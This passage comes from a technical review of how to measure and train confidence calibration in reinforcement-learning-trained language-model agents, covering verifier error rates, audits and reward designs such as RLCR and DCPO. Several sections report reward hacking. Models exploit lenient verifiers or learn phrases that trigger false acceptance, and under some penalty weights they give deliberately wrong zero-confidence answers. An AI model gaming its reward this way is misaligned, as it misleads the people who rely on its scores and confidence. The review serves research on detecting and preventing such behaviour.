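When an agent rates its own answers, the base rate is the agent's accuracy, which changes with training. If accuracy falls from 50% to 10%, the uncertainty term falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so the Brier score can improve because the agent gets more answers wrong. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes the usual correction, a skill score that compares the Brier score with that of a simple baseline forecaster. One version is 1 − Brier/uncertainty, which is 0 for agent A and 0.32 for agent B.

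In Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter agent played ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and stated at every step how likely it was to finish the task. Training with four calibration rewards lowered ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score from 0.25 to between 0.04 and 0.05. But only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always said 5.7% would have had an ECE of about 0 and a Brier score of 0.054. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning the base rate.

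The trained agents had learned more than the base rate. In the first three steps of each attempt, where that rate was 20%, an agent that always stated 20% would get a Brier score of 0.161. The trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157, and their AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

### Why ECE can fall without better confidence

If an agent is 95% confident in every answer and its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.15. Its confidence is as uninformative as before. The positive calibration error (PCE) that Ma and colleagues report can fall for the same reason:

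PCE = sum of (share of answers in the group) × (confidence − accuracy), over overconfident groups only

PCE also falls in this example, from 0.35 to 0.15. A tester calculates it from the agent's confidence in its chosen answer. Agent B is 90% sure of the side it favours and right 80% of the time, so its PCE is 0.10. Using its raw forecasts instead would count the 10% forecasts as underconfident and halve the result.

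In Ma and colleagues' detailed results for the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose by 15 points during GRPO training and ECE fell from 0.461 to 0.370, while PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505. Their text gives smaller figures of 0.312 and 0.362 for the same test, but in their results table these are averages over five tests.

Tan and colleagues use a simpler measure, calibration bias, which is accuracy minus average confidence. Its sign shows the direction of the error, but overconfidence on hard questions can cancel underconfidence on easy ones.

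### Groups that hide errors and groups that invent them

Suppose an agent gives 100 answers at about 85% confidence and gets 95 right, and gives another 100 at about 95% confidence and gets 85 right. If all 200 fall into one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the measured ECE is 0, even though confidence was off by 10 points in each set and the agent was right more often when it was less sure. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also warns that opposite errors can cancel out inside a group.

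Smaller groups cause the opposite problem, making calibration error look too large. If a perfectly calibrated agent has an 80% probability of getting each answer right, chance alone makes the measured ECE about 0.07 with ten groups of 20 answers, and about 0.02 with ten groups of 200. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that this bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that using groups with equal numbers of answers reduced it. When they chose among correction methods for ten image classifiers, they picked the best method for only three using the standard estimate, but for seven using their own.

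Reward training makes the problem worse because it pushes most answers towards full confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes that answers from modern models tend to fall into the few groups with the highest confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is then little more than average confidence minus accuracy.

No estimator can guarantee an accurate ECE for every agent, however many answers it uses. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose an alternative that needs no groups. The method sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome (1 or 0), multiplies neighbouring differences and averages the products. For a calibrated agent the products average zero. In the example with 200 answers they average about 0.01, the square of the 10-point error. Chance would move that estimate by about 0.007,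 so 200 answers are too few to be sure. With 1,000 answers, chance would move it by about 0.003.

### Scoring the same answers with both rewards

The most direct test for a flawed verifier is to score each training answer twice, once with the verifier that trains the agent and once with a much better one. Egashira and colleagues did this with the 256 answers their models produced at each step, without generating any extra. Because they went through the data only once, every question was new to the model. The estimate from a single step has a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, so the trend over many steps matters more.

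A training reward that rises while the true reward falls is strong evidence that the agent is exploiting the verifier. The size of the gap is harder to interpret. If a is accuracy,

training reward − true reward = FPR × (1 − a) − (1 − TPR) × a

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The gap between its acceptance rate and the true accuracy is +0.14 when accuracy is 20% and −0.04 when accuracy is 80%, even though the verifier has not changed. The gap is zero when accuracy is two thirds, because the two kinds of error cancel. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports the gap and also reports false positives and false negatives separately.

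Exploitation can also do damage while the true reward is still rising. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures this by comparing each run with a control trained on the exact verifier. With one lenient verifier, the 4-billion-parameter model earned less true reward than the control in every repeated run, and significantly less in most.

The test depends on how accurate the better verifier is. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of models as the reference. The weaker training verifier agreed with the panel's majority 76–82% of the time, and the stronger one agreed 92% of the time. Models trained with either verifier exploited it to some extent, but the comparison can't detect mistakes that the panel and a training verifier share.

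### Following confidence on fresh questions

Testing calibration in every saved version of the agent is better than testing it only at the end of training, which can't show whether the agent was already overconfident at the start. The tester gives each version the same questions, all newer than the model's training data, with the same prompt, sampling settings and confidence readout, and plots accuracy, AUROC and the average confidence of right and wrong answers. If the tester also uses these questions to choose the best version, that version's score will be too high because of maximisation bias.

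Rising average confidence in wrong answers is a warning sign, but it can also happen simply because the set of wrong answers has changed. Suppose an agent gets 60 questions wrong, 40 with 60% confidence and 20 with 90% confidence. If it learns to answer the first 40 correctly and its confidence on the other 20 stays the same, its average confidence in wrong answers rises from 70% to 90%, even though it is no surer of any mistake. Measuring the change in confidence only on questions the agent gets wrong both before and after training avoids this problem.

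AUROC needs a similar check because a high score can reflect easy tasks or late steps rather than insight into the current attempt. Hathidara's agents improved mainly at recognising which tasks they would fail. When successful attempts were compared only with failed attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, a formula that used only step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.79 on ALFWorld, while the trained agent's stated confidence reached 0.68.

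The recorded attempts also show why one measure of confidence is not enough. Before training, low token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. Training cut entropy to about a sixth of its original level. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85, while that of low entropy was 0.43, slightly worse than chance. Stated confidence alone would have suggested that the agent had learned to recognise its failures, even though, measured by entropy, it tended to be slightly more certain on the steps that failed.

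### Control runs and other models

A run with random rewards can serve as a control, and a run with shuffled rewards is a stricter one. Shuffling keeps the number of rewards in each group of answers the same but assigns them to answers at random, so the updates stay about the same size. Testers can subtract the control's change in confidence and its gain in accuracy from those of the real run.

One control run is rarely enough. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Averaging five runs of each kind reduces it to 1.9 points. Subtracting the control result can also understate learning, because the agent may learn from correct rewards the same formatting habits that random rewards happen to strengthen.

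A gain in only one model family may be real, but it provides little evidence about the training method. Agreement between families is weaker evidence if they share training data or a teacher model.

Failures in a second model family can have mundane causes. Tan and colleagues found similar trends in calibration bias across two generations of Qwen and one Gemma model, except when they trained Qwen3-4B on a set of hard mathematics problems. They attribute the exception to badly formatted answers, which lowered measured accuracy and so affected calibration.

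### Measuring the verifier again

A verifier's error rates can change during training, so testers can re-measure them at intervals by labelling a sample of the agent's current answers. The estimate of the false-positive rate becomes less precise as the agent improves, because the sample contains fewer wrong answers. If the agent is 90% accurate, about 26 of 256 sampled answers are wrong, and a measured false-positive rate of 20% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

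A rising false-positive rate can mean exploitation, or just that the agent's remaining mistakes are subtler. The share of accepted answers that are wrong, which Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) call the hacked share in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, helps distinguish the two. If acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the hacked share rises from one sixth to one half, reward has gone up, but the share of answers that are both accepted and right has fallen from 50% to 40%.

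*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* considers only the criteria that the verifier newly credits after training, and counts how many of them the reference panel rejects. This excludes mistakes that the verifier already made on the original model's answers.

### One attempt or many

An agent can improve its first answers while losing the ability to solve some questions at all. To test for this, researchers sample n answers per question and count the c right ones. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen answers is right is then

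1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

Suppose training raises an agent's success rate on one question from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 5% to 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 17.5% to 45%. The average chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts falls from about 90% to 50%, because the agent now never solves the second question. If its attempts at that question all give the same wrong answer, the agent has become certain of an error even though its single-attempt accuracy improved.

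The test works badly when guessing is easy. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. Sampling settings that allow more variety can also raise many-attempt accuracy without any change in what the agent has learned.

### Changing the rewards on purpose

For agents whose rewards drift, the clearest test is to change the rewards by a known amount at a known time. Before each reward, the agent gives a range that should contain it 95% of the time. The tester then counts how often the reward falls within that range, in short blocks before and after the change.

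In the café example, the average value of a lunch drops from 6 to 3 after 100 days, with a noise variance of 1. The table shows how often the value of the next lunch would fall within each diner's 95% range.

| Time | Filter that expects drift | Diner who averages all lunches |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 96% | 95% |
| First lunch after the change | 18% | 15% |
| After 10 new lunches | 82% | 23% |
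| After 30 | 95% | 37% |
| After 100 | 96% | 68% |

Coverage should be measured over short blocks because a long average hides temporary failures. Over 1,000 lunches, the filter's temporary drop would lower its overall coverage by only about half a percentage point. Noise can also hide smaller errors, since an estimate that is wrong by half a point still gives about 92% coverage for the next lunch. In simulations, it is therefore better to check whether the range for the average contains the true average. An agent could also pass by giving enormous ranges, so the results should include their width.

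Recovery time is the number of rounds until the agent's error falls below a chosen limit and stays there. With a limit of half a point, the filter takes about 18 lunches on average and the averaging diner takes 500. A diner who trusts only the latest lunch recovers after one visit but is typically off by a full point even when nothing changes, so testers should also report the error in stable periods. They should count runs that never recover, because leaving them out would make the agent look faster.

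Confidence should follow the same course as accuracy, falling after the change and rising again as the estimates improve.

### When nobody knows the true reward

Many tasks have no perfect verifier to compare with. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't replace one, even if it includes every answer, reward, probability and gradient. They argue that training responds only to the verifier, so the record would look exactly the same if some accepted answers were wrong instead of right. An alarm based on the record would therefore sound equally often in both cases. The proof assumes that the verifier is fixed and never rejects a right answer, and that no outside knowledge is available, such as the fact that thousands of different problems can't all have the answer 1.

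Someone therefore has to check some answers independently. The table gives the approximate 95% margins for an audit of randomly chosen answers.

| Answers checked | Accuracy near 80% | Accuracy near 50% | Difference between two audits near 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | ±14 points | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±8 | ±10 | ±11 |
| 200 | ±6 | ±7 | ±8 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 | ±3 | ±3.5 |

Detecting a small change in accuracy takes many more checked answers than detecting confident errors. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 75%, an evaluator needs about 1,100 checked answers before the fall and as many after it. But if an agent gives 50 answers at 98% confidence, only about one should be wrong. If the agent's confidence were accurate, five or more errors would occur in only about three of every 1,000 such sets.

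The usual formula gives margins that are too narrow in small audits. In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), nominal 95% intervals from 100 answers contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. If all 20 answers in an audit are right, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, which the paper recommends along with Bayesian intervals, runs from 84% to 100%.

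Repeated answers to the same question add less information than answers to new questions. If there are eight answers to each of 30 questions, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.6, the 240 answers give about as much information as 46 independent ones.

An audit can use an agent's confidence to choose which answers to check, without assuming that the confidence is accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) divides answers into groups by confidence, checks a random sample from each and weights the results by group size to estimate overall accuracy. With 200 checked answers from GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 points when larger groups got proportionally more checks and by 4.6 points when every group got the same number. A purely random audit would typically have been off by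 about 2.8 points, so grouping helps only modestly and can hurt. Checking only the low-confidence answers would miss the confident errors.

A language model can judge many more answers than people can, but its acceptance rate needs correcting. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's error rates from a small set of answers that people have also labelled. The corrected figure is

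accuracy = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a judge accepts 70% of an agent's answers, including 95% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the agent's accuracy is about 62%. If the judge actually accepts 40% of the wrong ones, the agent's accuracy is about 55%. Training the agent can change these rates, so each saved version needs a new set of human labels.

Choi and colleagues found that model judges rarely reduce the number of human labels needed. Under idealised assumptions, only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and judged model on MMLU-Pro needed fewer human labels than a direct random audit, and none did on a test that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but accepting every answer would have been correct 81% of the time. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers directly.

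The outcome of a forecast or long task may not be known until later. Testers can store the agent's original confidence and score it then, but they have to wait until every question in the set is settled. Suppose 60% of the events will happen before a deadline, at an even pace. Halfway through, 30% have happened and the rest still could. Scoring only the settled questions at that point would make an agent that always said 100% look perfect. The results also describe the agent as it was when it made the forecasts, which may differ from the version now in use.

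### Reading the measurements together

| Pattern | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises on fresh questions, well beyond a random-reward control, and AUROC holds steady or rises | The agent has learned and can still recognise its errors | Lucky runs, or a strength of one model family |
| Training reward rises while true reward falls | The agent is exploiting the verifier | Mistakes in the better verifier |
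| ECE falls as accuracy rises, but AUROC doesn't change | Answers have improved, but confidence is no more informative | Changes in how answers fall into groups |
| ECE falls and confidence gathers around average accuracy | The agent has learned its base rate | Real gains on some questions, which AUROC would show |
| Confidence rises on questions the agent keeps getting wrong | The agent is becoming surer of its errors | A change in the prompt or readout |
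| Scores rise about as much with random rewards | The gain comes from format, prompt or existing habits | Too few runs to see a difference |
| Single-attempt accuracy rises while many-attempt accuracy falls | The agent has concentrated on some solutions and lost others | Sampling settings that reduce variety |
| The false-positive rate and the hacked share both rise | The agent has learned to trigger verifier errors | Too few labelled answers |
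| Coverage drops after a change and soon recovers | The agent adapts, but was briefly overconfident | Ranges so wide that they hide errors |
| Coverage stays low while the ranges narrow | The agent is certain of a stale estimate | Further changes during the test |

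## Can training close the gap without losing accuracy?

Calibration rewards, which give a model a higher score when its stated confidence matches the outcome, can greatly reduce overconfidence. How much accuracy the model loses depends on the form of the reward, and every form relies on the verifier being right.

### RLCR: one reward for the answer and its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

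R = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score. It makes a wrong answer much more expensive when the model is sure of it:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p, which earns p². Since p² rises with p, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties, so in theory the Brier term does not reduce accuracy.

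They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
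| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model that rates the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On the other tests it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. AUROC on those tests was 0.68, against 0.50 with the correctness reward, so the model had learned not just its average accuracy but also to tend to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, accuracy on mathematics tests was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% without it, and ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

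Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without the analysis.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A reward that combines correctness with a calibration penalty can still favor deliberately wrong answers if the penalty is too large relative to the correctness term. Tan and colleagues, whose model stopped answering correctly when the Brier score was its only reward, also tested rewards that include a term for correctness. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that has a chance p of being correct and reports it honestly earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model does better by giving one whenever it would probably be wrong. With a logarithmic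 penalty of ordinary weight, a deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever p is below about 65%.

Qwen2.5-3B learned to do this on a version of HotpotQA with missing sources:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR's reward) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
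| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The double penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on a harder set. Tan and colleagues don't yet know when a model will discover the loophole, but they prove which rewards have no loophole, and RLCR's reward is one of them.

Rewards without the loophole can still differ in whether they penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. Suppose the true probability of being right is 70%. Under RLCR, stating 90% or 50% instead of 70% lowers the average reward by 0.04. Another scheme gives a model that states confidence q a reward of q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Stating 70% still gives the highest average reward, but stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% by only 0.05, so a model that can't judge its chances exactly has reason to err on the low side.

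Tan and colleagues ordered eight such schemes from those that favor overconfidence to those that favor underconfidence, with the plain correctness reward first, RLCR's in the middle and this one last. The trained models' biases mostly followed that order. However, schemes at the cautious end can reduce accuracy. On the harder mathematics set, accuracy on easy questions was 53.1% with the correctness reward, 51.1% with RLCR's and 33.1% with the most cautious scheme.

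### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

MIT EECS, in *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, describes RLCR as a fix that gives up no accuracy. Ma and colleagues disagree, having found that Qwen3-8B averaged 56.5% on five mathematics tests when trained with RLCR and 60.4% when trained with GRPO. They attribute the difference to a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration, although their proof holds accuracy fixed. About three quarters of the difference came from the two AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each, so chance may account for some of it.

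Their own method, DCPO, splits each output in two. The reasoning and answer earn the usual 1 or 0. The confidence that follows has its own reward, which is higher the closer the confidence is to a target:

target = λ × (share of the group that is right) + (1 − λ) × y

GRPO then calculates a separate advantage for each part and applies it only to that part's tokens. The two parts still share the model's weights, so the separation is incomplete.

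The group's success rate is a steadier guide than a single outcome. If six of eight answers are right and λ is 0.5, which weights the success rate and the outcome equally, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. But DCPO uses the absolute difference between confidence and target, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper scoring rule. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the confidence that minimizes the average absolute difference is 0.875, the more common target, although the model is right only 75% of the time. Minimizing the squared difference would give 0.75.

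DCPO still did well in Ma and colleagues' tests, with an accuracy of 60.8%. They report that ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128, but 0.435 is the untrained model's ECE. Ordinary GRPO lowered the ECE of stated confidence to 0.372 and RLCR lowered it to 0.139, so DCPO improved on RLCR mainly in accuracy. Without the separate advantages, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* retested all three methods three times each on the same starting model. The table gives accuracy followed by the ECE of stated confidence.

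| Tests | GRPO | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Mathematics, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |
| Programming, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | 58.1%, 0.182 | 55.3%, 0.075 | 57.6%, 0.153 |

GRPO's 57.4% is lower than the 60.4% above because here the model also had to state its confidence. In the retest, DCPO was again more accurate than RLCR but no longer better calibrated. On mathematics, DCPO's ECE was no better than GRPO's.

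RLCR lost two to three points of accuracy in the retest. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found a larger loss on HotpotQA. On average across three models, the correctness reward raised accuracy by 32.1% of its starting value, compared with 20.8% for RLCR and 22.7% for the paper's own method.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* attributes part of the gap to writing confidence as a number. Models tend to reuse a few values, so right and wrong answers end up with the same ones. Its method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens and uses the probability of one relative to the other as the confidence. Because the model calculates this value instead of sampling it as text, training can adjust it directly. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome is far from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes.

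In one run on mathematics, CREDO reached an accuracy of 75.3% and an ECE of 0.094. Without the extra weight for surprising outcomes, accuracy was 72.1%, so taking account of the model's overconfidence during training seems to have helped it learn. Over three runs, 98.6% of the more confident half of CREDO's answers were correct, compared with 95.8% for DCPO and 92.7% for GRPO. CREDO's inventors reported these figures, just as DCPO's inventors reported its first results.

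### Agents that use tools

Tools can change an agent's confidence as well as its accuracy. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with tools, and after reinforcement learning with tools, using only questions the model got wrong in all three conditions. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the model's average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 0.88 without web search to 0.95 after training with it. On MATH-500, it fell from 0.97 without a code interpreter to 0.89 after training with one.

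Xuan and colleagues suggest that faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

They then trained search agents with RLCR's reward, and some lost much of their accuracy. At the same stated confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence, 0.2 at 10% and nothing at 0%. An agent that always says 0% therefore has no incentive to be right, even though a better strategy exists. Their alternative reward keeps a margin. A right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) and a wrong one −β₂q², so even the most hesitant right answer earns at least 1 more than any wrong one. The results on Natural Questions, again as accuracy and ECE, were:

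| Model | Correctness reward | RLCR's reward | Reward with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1%, 0.528 | 22.3%, 0.091 | 45.5%, 0.303 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7%, 0.452 | 28.5%, 0.115 | 45.5%, 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1%, 0.363 | 65.2%, 0.221 | 69.3%, 0.238 |

Good calibration can be misleading, as it was for the smallest model. With RLCR's reward, this model had an AUROC of 0.94 and an excellent ECE, but it answered only about half as many questions correctly. Its Brier score equaled its ECE, which suggests that almost all its confidence scores were 0% or 100%. The margin prevented the collapse but tripled the ECE.

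### Predicting failure over a long task

In a task with dozens of steps, several actions may be reasonable at any point, and only the final result shows whether the attempt worked. Hathidara therefore scored the confidence at every step against that result. GRPO already runs several attempts at each task, so this scoring needs no extra labels.

The resulting fall in ECE on ALFWorld came largely from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds, but training also made its high confidence a better indicator of success. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share that belonged to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. In a control run that rewarded only the correct format, the share was 47%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, 19% to 20%.

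Unlike on ALFWorld, the agent became better on TextWorld, another text game, at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, though only in the first few steps. Including a calibration term in the reward mattered more than its exact formula. When Hathidara trained on recorded attempts at WebShop, six calibration rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for a reward with no calibration term. These results don't contradict Tan and colleagues' finding, because AUROC measures the order of the confidences and their finding concerned the level.

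### Metacognitive feedback

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) mainly rewards a model for faithfulness. A model is faithful when its stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, rather than how often that answer is correct. Smaller parts of the reward are for correctness, calibration and format.

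The model also has to predict how faithful its own confidences are. If it predicts F and the true value is G, the prediction's score is Z = 1 − (F − G)². When an output is more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z, which doubles that part if the prediction is exact.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten datasets. The Brier score here compares the model's consistency, rather than its stated confidence, with the truth.

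| Model | Training | Faithfulness (1 is best) | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Same rewards, no self-judgement | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | With self-judgement | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Same rewards, no self-judgement | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | With self-judgement | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Self-judgement made both models more faithful but worsened Llama's Brier score, so a more faithful model is not necessarily better calibrated. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time and reports 100% confidence is perfectly faithful. This training helps users see which answers a model would give consistently, but it can't by itself correct consistent errors.

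### When the verifier is wrong

The other methods in this section treat the verifier's verdict as the truth. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones, and a model is right half the time but can't tell when. The verifier accepts

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

of its answers. The outcome that RLCR scores is now acceptance, so it teaches the model to say 0.65 when 0.5 would be honest. Measured against the verifier, its calibration looks perfect, with an ECE of 0, while its true ECE is 0.15.

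In general, the model learns to report the verifier's acceptance rate, FPR + J × accuracy, where J = TPR − FPR is 0.7 here. With this verifier, a model that is right 90% of the time learns to report a confidence of 0.93, and one that is right 20% of the time learns to report 0.44, so overconfidence is greatest on the hardest questions. A verifier that is too strict makes the model underconfident. If it rejected a fifth of right answers and every wrong one, the model that is right half the time would learn to report 0.40.

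DCPO's group average does not solve this problem. It evens out luck between answers, but the average itself is 0.65 instead of 0.5.

Verifier errors that the model can detect are worse. Suppose the same verifier accepts wrong answers only when they contain a certain phrase, and that right answers never contain it. The phrase then appears in 15% of all answers. A model that detects the pattern learns to report 100% confidence in these answers. Its average confidence is still 0.65, but the overconfidence is now concentrated in answers that are all wrong, where it does the most harm.

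If the error rates are known and the errors are random, a trainer can correct for them. Using (r − FPR)/J instead of each verdict r as the target for confidence turns an acceptance into 1 and a rejection into −0.43. For the model that is right half the time, these targets average 0.5, so the confidence that minimizes a squared penalty is again 0.5. The correction depends on accurate estimates of the error rates. If the verifier accepts 40% of wrong answers but the trainer assumes 30%, the model learns to report a confidence of 0.57.

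These figures were calculated, not measured. None of the calibration experiments described here deliberately corrupted the verifier and then compared the trained confidence with the truth. Tan and colleagues list errors in the correctness check as a limitation that could affect confidence. Rad and colleagues did corrupt a verifier but measured only accuracy.

### Recalibrating after a change

None of these experiments changed the reward rule partway through training either, but some results show why calibration can go out of date. The second model that Damani and colleagues trained to rate answers had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on unfamiliar tests. When Ma and colleagues trained DCPO's confidence on answers that the current model had not produced, ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.223 and accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Confidence has to be trained on the agent's current behaviour, and an earlier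 correction may no longer be right.

A standard way to follow such changes is adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of an agent's ranges according to how often they fail. In a simple version for 95% ranges, the agent updates the distance from its estimate to either end of the range after every outcome:

new half-width = old half-width + η × (miss − 0.05)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a step size η of 0.5, each miss adds 0.475 to the half-width and each success subtracts 0.025, so the half-width ends where it started only if 5% of outcomes are misses. Over T rounds, the share of misses is 0.05 + (final half-width − initial half-width)/(ηT). As long as the half-width stays within fixed limits, this share approaches 5% as T grows, however the rewards change.

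The diner who averages all past lunches could use this rule. Ten lunches after the new cook arrives, the diner's usual range of about ±2 would contain only 23% of lunches. With the rule, the range would have widened to about ±3.8 and would contain roughly 85%. The diner's estimate would still be 2.7 too high, and only forgetting the old lunches would make it accurate.

The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, which can hide temporary failures, and the rule requires true outcomes. Eating a lunch shows how good it is, but a language model's answer may be judged only by a verifier. If the verifier accepts 65% of the answers from a model that is right half the time, recalibrating on those verdicts would keep the model's confidence at 0.65.
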